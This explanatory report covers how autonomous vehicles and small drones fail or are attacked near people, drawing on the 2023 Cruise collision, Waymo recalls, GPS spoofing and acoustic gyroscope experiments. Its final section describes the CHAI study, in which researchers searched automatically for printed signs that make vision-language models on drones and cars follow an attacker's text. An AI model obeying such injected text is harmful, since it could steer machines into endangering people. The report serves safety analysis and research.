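# Vulnerabilities of autonomous vehicles and small drones that operate near people, and how defence planners assess risks they cannot yet characterise

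## Machines near people, and the difference between a known risk and an unknown one

Autonomous vehicles and small drones move among people for stretches of time without a person steering them. They include driverless taxis, delivery drones and micro-drones, the palm-sized aircraft that soldiers send ahead to look around a corner. A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft light enough for one person to carry and launch. These machines depend on people far more than the word "autonomous" suggests. People ride in them, walk in front of them, pick them up, monitor them from a desk and, in war or crime, try to bring them down. These contacts make up the machine's human interface, which is every point at which a person affects the machine or the machine affects a person.

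The word "autonomy" has no settled meaning. Lisinska (2021), in *Autonomous vehicles*, a review of British policy on self-driving cars, ships and drones, found writers using "autonomy" and "automation" interchangeably. Her working definition counts people as part of the system, along with software and hardware. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, go further, treating autonomy as one capability of a system that sits inside organisations, policies and human control. They hold that no truly autonomous system exists. The most useful definition for what follows is therefore that an autonomous system is a machine or program that acts within the authority people have delegated to it and the limits they have set. This wording follows the Defense Science Board, the committee that advises the Pentagon on science.

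### Sensing, deciding and acting

Each of these machines works in a loop. Sensors take readings, and software uses them to select an action, which is all that "deciding" means here. Motors then carry out the action, which changes what the sensors register next.

A delivery drone, for example, may lower a parcel on a line into a back garden. A satellite receiver tells the drone its position, and a downward-facing camera takes a picture of the lawn. Software compares the picture with the examples of clear lawns it was trained on, then chooses whether to lower the parcel, wait, or fly home. If it chooses to lower the parcel, the rotors hold the drone still while a winch lets out the line. The drone repeats this cycle many times during a single delivery.

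People can affect the aircraft's operation at every step. A neighbour may string up a clothesline too thin for the camera to pick out, so the aircraft wrongly registers the lawn as clear. Someone with a radio transmitter can do worse by spoofing, which means sending the receiver a counterfeit satellite signal that it accepts as real. At the deciding step, a supervisor in a control room may have approved the garden from an old photograph. At the acting step, the parcel may snag on a bush and the customer may tug at the line, unintentionally changing the flight as the rotors tilt the aircraft to compensate.

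The British code of practice for uncrewed ships, which Lisinska reproduces, grades vessels by how much control people keep. A "directed" vessel may sense its surroundings and suggest an action, but it acts only if the operator permits it. A "delegated" vessel announces what it is about to do, then acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. A "monitored" vessel acts and then reports. The delegated arrangement works only if the operator can understand the announcement before the time runs out.

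Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, model the person and the machine as two loops, each observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. They look for problems where the output of one loop becomes something the other has to observe. A recommendation may change too often to follow, or take too long to understand. Either can happen while the person and the machine are each working normally.

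### Five roles, and what each can break or suffer

The operator sets the task and supervises it. Operators do most damage by using a machine outside the conditions it was designed for. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the safety of automated functions in road vehicles, gives the example of a driver in a city who switches on a function meant for motorways, and the car fails to react to a stop sign (ISO, 2022). A driver can be hurt in a crash, while a remote supervisor is more likely to be blamed for it.

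The handler carries, charges, launches, catches and repairs the machine. For a car, this is mostly a mechanic's job done with the engine off, but the handler of a small drone works outdoors, in a hurry, with fingers close to the rotors. A handler who fits a battery badly or hangs a load off-centre can make the drone crash, and is the person most likely to be standing next to it when it does.

Passengers have little control and no easy way out. They can still make things worse. ISO's example is a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself. That act cannot cause a crash, but it can turn a minor one into a serious one, and ISO files it under "indirect misuse" for that reason. (The driver who used the motorway function in town committed "direct misuse", since the act itself set off the dangerous behaviour.)

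Bystanders have not agreed to the risk, and nobody has trained them or told them what the machine can and cannot detect. Their behaviour also changes as they get used to it. A pedestrian who has seen driverless cars stop many times may step out in front of the next one with less care, so a car may end up operating among pedestrians who are less cautious than those it was tested with.

The opponent wants the machine to fail or to do something its owner does not want. A system's attack surface is the set of points at which someone can deliberately influence it. For a machine that works outdoors among strangers, this includes anything its sensors can detect. The opponent may also be the target of an armed machine, and so have a strong reason to study its weaknesses. One person can hold several of these roles. A soldier who launches a micro-drone by hand is first its handler and then its operator,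 and is also a bystander to other people's drones.

### Accident, attack and misplaced trust

Engineers tend to assign accidents and attacks to different departments. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system unintentionally stops doing what it should, whereas an attack is deliberate. ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in a vehicle's design and foreseeable misuse, while a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security. The previous edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), acknowledges that security risks can also produce hazardous behaviour but excludes them.

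The division is useful for organising work but describes machines less well, because the same weakness can cause an accident or be exploited in an attack. In ISO's own example of an accident, a car with automatic emergency braking is on a motorway when its software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes hard. Anyone who learns which sign caused this can put up another. That sign is then an adversarial input, meaning an object, image or text made so that a machine-learning system misreads it. Larwood and colleagues describe the underlying property as instability, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Their simplest example is a display that shows green above 50 per cent and red below it, so it flickers when the reading hovers around 50. They note that adversarial attacks exploit a similar structure in modern AI systems.

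Fallback behaviour is a safeguard in which a machine responds to a detected problem, for example by stopping or pulling over. It protects people in most accidents, but anyone who can cause the machine to detect a problem can also make it stop.

The two cases differ in how often they occur. An engineer can count the confusing signs on a motorway, but the number an opponent will put up depends on what the opponent knows and wants, and on whether the last sign worked.

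Weaknesses would matter less if the person watching the machine always caught its errors. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor who checks a system that is right 999 times in a thousand learns that checking is nearly always wasted effort, and is then unprepared for the thousandth case. ISO names overconfidence as a cause of misuse, and Lisinska mentions American accidents in which drivers using assistance features had stopped watching the road. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the bias with a hypothetical air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may ignore the system from then on, or follow it without understanding it. They based the example on a real event in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft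 sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. That event is evidence of how workload affects people, but not of automation bias, which the hypothetical case only makes plausible. Larwood and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance.

### Knight's distinction, and what lies outside it

Judgements of how serious such weaknesses are usually start from probabilities, but the economist Frank Knight explained why these are sometimes missing. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is almost unique. Knight argued that a measurable risk is in effect not an uncertainty at all,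 since an insurer with enough similar policies can plan around it.

A motor failure on a delivery drone is a risk in this sense, because the company can estimate the failure rate from the logged hours of thousands of identical motors. Whether thieves in a particular city will start spoofing delivery drones next year is an uncertainty. The outcome is easy to picture, but there are no comparable cities and years from which to estimate its probability.

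Knight also observed that people facing a single case treat known and unknown risks alike. They express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and feel about it as they would about a real probability. Once both risks are in the same spreadsheet, "ten per cent" beside the spoofing threat looks just like "ten per cent" beside the motor, and it is hard to tell which figure is based on records.

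Not having an outcome on the list is worse than not knowing its probability. Knight has no category for unlisted outcomes, though he comes closest in a passing remark about occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Any example has to come from hindsight, because naming an outcome puts it on the list.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

Carmakers address this last category in their safety work through ISO 21448. The older standard series, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing is broken, because the specification left something out, such as an uncommon road sign, or because the equipment has limits, such as the range of a camera. ISO calls these gaps and limits functional insufficiencies. One of them can lie dormant for years until a particular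 circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it.

Every situation a vehicle might meet falls into one of four areas, depending on whether it leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about it. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks (2022)* lists these areas in order. The delivery drone can illustrate them, although ISO wrote the standard only for road vehicles.

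| Area | The delivery drone | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known safe | An empty lawn in daylight | Check that software updates keep it safe |
| 2. Known unsafe | A clothesline too thin for the camera | Estimate the risk, then change the design or refuse such gardens |
| 3. Unknown unsafe | No example possible in advance | Search, and test enough to argue that little remains |
| 4. Unknown safe | A garden ornament that nobody considered and that the software happens to handle well | Nothing urgent |

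Finding a hazard moves it up the table from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it from area 2 to area 1. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)* describes the approach as original because it explicitly addresses unknown unsafe scenarios, in which the system is dangerous but which nobody has yet identified.

In their summary of the standard in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) warn that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are. A developer could shrink area 3 considerably by finding and fixing a thousand trivial hazards without fixing the one that kills people.

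### Why the usual product fails for the third area

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In practice analysts often multiply the two for each scenario and add up the results:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where p is how often a scenario leads to harm and h is how bad the harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes 100,000 deliveries a year, that one customer in 50,000 pulls the drone down by its line, and that the average injury costs $10,000. The scenario contributes two injuries, or $20,000 a year. For the spoofing thieves the company can estimate h but not p, so it can only run the sum for a range of guesses. That is unsatisfying, but it is still a sum.

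Even in area 2, multiplying probabilities can understate the risk. ISO describes a driver-assistance system that harms someone only if three things coincide: the driver is inattentive, one condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another stops the cabin camera from detecting the inattention. If each occurs one time in a thousand, independently, all three coincide one time in a billion. But if the same low sun dazzles the road camera and washes out the driver's face in the cabin camera, the two conditions occur together, and the figure rises to one in a million. Because of this general kind of dependence, the standard requires developers to account for the statistical link between being in a scenario and meeting a triggering condition there, as Reichenbächer and colleagues report.

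For area 3, an analyst has no p or h and cannot know how many terms are missing. Omitting those terms is not neutral, because it has the same effect on the total as setting them to zero. *What's Really Different with AI? (2025)* attributes this gap to the limits of human knowledge, since developers cannot foresee every situation that a system will encounter. More diligence reduces the number of missing terms but cannot show that none remain.

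*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk (2025)* explains that the standard still requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets their acceptance criteria. They estimate this risk as a whole instead of scenario by scenario, for instance by running the vehicle for a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Statistical methods can turn such a record into an upper limit on how often rare failures occur, but a clean record does not identify those failures or show how severe the first one will be. The limit also holds only if the test conditions represent the conditions of use, and an opponent has every reason to choose conditions that the tests do not represent.

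ISO's remaining safeguard is to keep monitoring after release and to reopen the risk evaluation when a new hazard appears. This works best for a manufacturer whose cars send back data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that some of the necessary information, such as when a driver unexpectedly takes over, can come only from customers' own vehicles. A small drone lost behind enemy lines sends back much less. Whether a hazard is unknown also depends on who is assessing it. A hazard can fall in area 3 for one army because the event is rare or because people have changed their behaviour since the tests, but also because a handler never reported the accident or because another army found the weakness first and kept it secret.

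## Robotaxis among pedestrians: the 2023 Cruise collision and later fleet failures

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2023 two companies ran them in San Francisco: Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. Their failures are unusually well documented because the cars record video and sensor data, which regulators can request. The best documented is the collision of 2 October 2023, when a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another driver had just hit, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

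Most of what outsiders know about the collision comes from one filing. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the law firm represented both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer, advises readers in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to assume that the filing shows Cruise in the best possible light, but he still relies on its timings, which come largely from the car's cameras and logs.

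### The collision at Fifth and Market

At about 9.29 p.m. the robotaxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light in the outer of two lanes. A Nissan with a human driver waited beside it in the inner lane. Both moved off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman began to cross in front of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

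| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she pauses in front of the Nissan | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
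| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi's software at first identified the pedestrian correctly, classifying her as one 38 seconds before the impact and tracking her across the car's own lane. The car kept accelerating while she was in the lane because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whereas the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane.

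The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But according to Exponent, it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other, so it could not predict that a collision might put one of them in the next lane. After the Nissan struck her, she tumbled over its bonnet and roof, and the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected an object it could not identify in the road ahead.

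Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because she landed only 0.78 seconds before the impact and attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond even to a hazard they expect. A brake command at the instant she landed would have prevented contact, and the software issued one about half a second later. Koopman takes this as proof that the car had time to stop, but the evidence is weak because it leaves the software no time to recognise what had landed in front of the car.

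His better argument concerns the two seconds before that, when the robotaxi's camera had already captured the Nissan hitting her. Exponent wrote that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact could have prevented contact, although the redacted pages may contain an explanation.

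### Why the car pulled forward

A safeguard caused the dragging. After a collision, the software rated its severity, based partly on the kind of object involved and partly on which side of the car had made contact. If the collision was severe, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. If it was milder, the car was meant to make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road to get out of traffic. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Koopman dislikes the name because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky option.

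This rule led to the dragging only because of two errors. The software located the impact using its last tracking data for the object. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the lidar, the car's laser ranging sensors, could not detect most of her. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, remained in view. The software therefore placed her beside the car and treated a frontal collision as a side impact, which called for the milder response.

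The other error was in the map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car had already stopped in that lane, as the manoeuvre required, but the mislabelling led the software to reject the spot, and the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. With a correct map, it might have stayed there despite the first error.

The software that handled collisions already treated every object other than a motor vehicle or something of similar size as a vulnerable person, so better recognition of people would not have changed this response. It misjudged where the pedestrian was, although her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout and the software briefly detected her legs without classifying them. The dragging ended because her body was resisting the car's motion and one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which triggered a different fallback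 designed for mechanical faults. Koopman reports that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. In the terms of ISO 21448, as Koopman also observes, the cause was a functional insufficiency, and very specific circumstances activated it. The collision injured a pedestrian and turned an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, according to *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In its later summary of the case, NHTSA repeats Cruise's description of the hazard, which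 could arise when the car hit someone already close to the ground in front of it.

Before the accident, this kind of collision might not have been on anyone's list of hazards to study. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety work. His point is sound, but following it would not by itself have shown developers which of many far-fetched collisions to study.

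Driving more miles first might not have revealed the problem either. In a chronology that Cruise gave to NHTSA, the company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If such events occur independently and on average once every M miles, the chance of meeting at least one in m miles is

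P = 1 − e^(−m/M)

Over five million miles, this gives a 5 to 39 per cent chance of such a collision. Cruise was therefore unlucky by its own estimate, but that estimate was made after a single event and deserves the caution Knight urged for single cases.

Information about the accident also spread slowly outside Cruise. A contractor photographed a trail of blood at the scene that night, and an engineer posted at 3.45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received this information before Cruise met state and federal regulators later that day. Nobody at those meetings pointed out the dragging. Cruise relied on a video to show it, but the internet connections may have failed. The lawyers found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permit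 on 24 October. For about three weeks, other operators had little chance to check their own cars for the same hazard.

### Stopping cars with traffic cones

Three months before the collision, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel had worked out how to trigger a robotaxi's fallback behaviour on purpose by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of such incidents, in which the car stayed frozen until someone took the cone off. Mission Local (2023) followed four members on 8 July, their fourth night out that week. They carried the cones by bicycle and had reached their third and last car by 10.40 p.m.

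*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the activists were campaigning against the expansion of both companies' services. In a TikTok video, the group also showed how to disable the cars with traffic cones. In KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an organiser described the appeal of a car with billions of dollars behind it "just being disabled by a common traffic cone". A cone costs little and requires no knowledge of the software, whereas researchers have used far more elaborate equipment to mislead car sensors in laboratories.

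The cars probably stop because their sensors detect an object touching them, or very close to them, and the software has no safe way to drive off. Stopping is a reasonable response, and making the cars ignore objects on their bonnets would be a poor remedy. Remote staff watching the October collision saw the pedestrian on the bonnet of the Cruise car before it ran her over. A car designed to stop for a person in that position may also stop for a cone, at least until the software can reliably tell them apart.

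KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that Waymo called the protests "vandalism". The protests changed the cars' operating conditions. Before July 2023, test miles would have included plenty of cones on the road but hardly any on bonnets. Cones on bonnets then became more common because people had watched the cars and learned how they respond. A failure rate that engineers had measured accurately over the earlier miles would have been wrong a few weeks later. Engineers could not have used it to predict the next rate either, because that depended on how many people joined the protests and how long they continued.

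Stranded robotaxis had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman conjectures that this pressure may help explain why Cruise's software was so quick to clear the lane after a crash, but the published parts of Exponent's analysis do not settle the question. If he is right, complaints about cars that stopped too readily contributed to one moving when it should have stayed still. A car that stays put can block an ambulance and is easy to immobilise, but one that pulls over may drag a person trapped underneath unless it detects them.

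### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Protesters' cones stopped cars one at a time, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stopped many at once. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's cars froze mid-journey, some in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), put the affected area at nearly a third of the city and attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights.

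Waymo's software was already designed to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and the company counted more than 7,000 that its cars crossed successfully that day. But the software sometimes first sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith quotes the company's explanation that the outage caused a concentrated spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for a reply.

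In a hypothetical fleet, remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. Even with that spare capacity, an outage that raises requests to 60 a minute makes the queue grow by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. The stationary cars also hold up traffic, including other robotaxis.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) stressed a different cause. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, so cars could lose contact with the people supervising them. The two explanations are compatible, since a car stands still whether its request for help is stuck in a queue or never arrives. The power cut both increased the cars' need for help and reduced the means of providing it. ISO gives a similar example of one event causing two failures, in which low sun blinds two cameras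 at once.

Smith noticed from the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Waymo then updated its software to give every car more information about regional power cuts.

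That deals with the hazard the company now knows about. Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of cars freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire, when clear roads would matter more and the networks might be in worse shape. The fleet's dependence on remote staff also exposes it to attack, because an opponent who could overload those staff or cut them off might strand many cars without going near any of them.

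### School buses, floods and closed lanes

The power cut showed that Waymo's cars relied on the same remote staff and mobile network. They also share their software. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta broadcast footage of a Waymo car driving around one. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 illegal passes, including one with a student still in the road. Nobody was injured.

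In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. The cars had responded to the bus, but the software let them proceed too early. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If those features contributed, this would be another case in which a rule meant to keep traffic moving made a car move at the wrong time.

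The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software by the end of November 2025, but the problem continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents independently of the regulator, is examining a further incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Its cars had nevertheless kept passing school buses for months after the company identified the hazard and issued a remedy.

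Other recalls followed during 2026. On 20 April an unoccupied car drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for deep water without stopping it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with an estimated defect rate of 100 per cent. The rate is that high because every car has the same software. If one robotaxi misjudges a flood, the rest of the fleet will probably respond in the same way to the same water, whereas one human driver's mistake reveals little about the next driver.

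Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo sent an interim fix to its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident, and nobody could correct the behaviour of several thousand human drivers that quickly. The speed helps only if the fix works, which it did not in the school bus case.

Roadworks have been harder to deal with. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, after at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways over the same kind of incident, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. It also reports two new recalls on 19 November. One again concerned closed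 lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update for that problem on 6 November.

### What the crash rates cover

Waymo responds to this record by claiming that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. In the cities where it operates, the company claims 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports the company's figure of 80 per cent fewer injury crashes of any severity. NPR, citing NHTSA figures, reported that the fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding two million a week. The percentages are Waymo's own comparisons,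 not a regulator's finding, although NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the general claim.

Reductions this large are hard to dismiss, and none of the failures above refutes them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average driver has good reason to prefer the Waymo. But the percentages depend on which human drivers and roads the company uses for comparison. They also combine miles driven by different versions of the software, so they apply to the next version only if it is no worse.

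Judging a single collision also requires a comparison with human drivers. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. That may well be true, but it relies on a model of what a human would have done. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating.

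An injury rate also leaves out much of what went wrong. It counts illegally passing a school bus only if the car hits someone, and a blocked street only if somebody counts the patients whose ambulance came late. Averages also hide clustering. If each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any given day, the fleet averages one stall a day whether the cars stall independently or all at once. Few people would notice the independent stalls, but if the cars all stall together, the city has none for years and then 1,000 in one afternoon.

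A hazard that is rare per mile can still recur within a year in a large fleet. Cruise estimated that the type of collision it had in 2023 might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was by late 2025, would encounter a hazard of that frequency once every 5 to 50 weeks.

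## Experiments that mislead drones, cars and robots

Operators discovered most of the robotaxi failures after they happened on public roads. Researchers can search for weaknesses more directly by building an attack and testing it repeatedly. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the machine does what the attacker intended. That rate depends heavily on how much access the researchers assume the attacker has. The protesters who stopped robotaxis with traffic cones needed no inside knowledge, but some experiments assume the attacker has a complete copy of a robot's safety software or a computer already plugged into the vehicle.

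### False satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals sent by several satellites. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and the GPS signals that civilian drones use are unencrypted. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, explain that a spoofer therefore only has to transmit an imitation slightly stronger than the real signal. The receiver then calculates a false position, and the flight software corrects an error that does not exist. If the false signal indicates that a hovering drone is rising, for example, the software makes it descend. Spoofing is harder for a drone to detect than jamming, a cruder attack that drowns the signals in noise, because the false position looks normal. A jammed drone can detect that it has lost its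 position and switch to a fallback.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated the attack in June 2012 at White Sands, a missile range in New Mexico. Transmitting from a distance, they took over the navigation of a small helicopter drone and sent it diving towards the ground. They needed a transmitter within range, but no access to the aircraft or its software. The physical test involved one drone at one site, so it could show only that spoofing was possible. It did not compare defences or produce a success rate that would apply elsewhere.

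Evidence from conflicts is harder to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues attribute Iran's 2011 capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone to jamming and spoofing, but this is Iran's account and the United States has never confirmed it. They also describe an S-100 drone that crashed into its own control vehicle during a 2012 test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean GPS interference had caused the crash. More recently, Ukraine's air force has regularly counted Russian attack drones that went astray because of electronic warfare. Those counts come from one side in the war and do not separate jamming from spoofing, so they are evidence that such methods are routinely used but not of how often spoofing works.

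In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) describe industry practice for detecting and countering spoofing as relatively mature. One common defence compares the satellite position with readings from other sensors. If the receiver reports a ten-metre climb while the barometer registers none, the software can reject the satellite reading. But two sensors never agree exactly, so the software has to tolerate small differences, and a careful spoofer may be able to stay within that tolerance.

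### Sound against gyroscopes

A sensor can also give false readings when something disturbs its physical parts. A small drone's gyroscope contains a microscopic silicon structure that vibrates constantly. When the drone turns, the vibration shifts sideways, and the sensor converts the shift into a rate of rotation. The flight software uses this rate many times a second to keep the drone level. A loud tone at the structure's resonant frequency, the pitch at which it shakes most readily, can produce a similar shift when the drone is not turning. The software then tries to correct the false tilt by speeding up some rotors and slowing others.

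In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Yunmok Son and colleagues in South Korea tested whether sound could disrupt the gyroscopes in drones. They played tones from an ordinary loudspeaker at 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. They then tested two drones fitted with vulnerable types. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other did not, so a drone with a vulnerable gyroscope will not necessarily crash.

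The 20 crashes were physical, but the researchers had mounted the speaker on the drone, close to the sensor. An attacker on the ground would need much louder equipment because sound weakens quickly with distance. The experiment therefore measured what happens once the sound reaches the gyroscope, but not how often an attacker could get it there.

In 2017 researchers at the universities of Michigan and South Carolina extended the idea to accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, by using sound to make them register movements that had not occurred. *SoK*, a review of research on the security of humanoid robots by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), lists filtering, shielding and cross-checks between sensors among the existing remedies for sensor attacks, including those that make motion readings drift.

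Writers sometimes apply the Korean result to machines that nobody has tested this way. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) assesses the security of the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. It cites the Korean study when describing some of the robot's sensors as susceptible to sound, but reports no acoustic test of the G1. Eight of the 15 gyroscopes in the Korean study did not resonate at the frequencies tried, so only a measurement could show whether the G1's sensors are susceptible.

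### Signs that a machine follows as orders

Some experimental drones and cars now use a vision-language model, a program that accepts pictures and text as input and produces text. A drone's software might send the model a photograph and ask which of two roofs is safe to land on. A conventional controller then carries out the answer. The model processes any words in the photograph along with the question, and it cannot reliably separate information from instructions. Anyone who can put text in front of the camera can therefore try to give the machine an order. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) notes that people had previously understood such attacks as limited to text entered directly into an AI system.

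In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that reliably mislead vehicles. They assume an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle, hack it or inspect its model's internal workings, but who can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions that the vehicle's software gives the model. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documentation often discloses those instructions, or that they leak.

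Improvised signs often failed. In one driving scene, the model correctly chose to stop for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on, and changed its answer only when the researchers altered the sign's colours. They therefore automated the search for effective signs. A second language model proposed short phrases and received feedback on which ones had worked, and an optimisation program then adjusted the colours. The program scored each sign by how often it produced the desired answer across a set of pictures, which favoured signs that worked from many viewpoints over signs tailored to a single photograph.

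The main tests covered three tasks. One drone had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one, another had to find a particular police car, and a car had to respond to people on a crossing. The table shows the percentage of times the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
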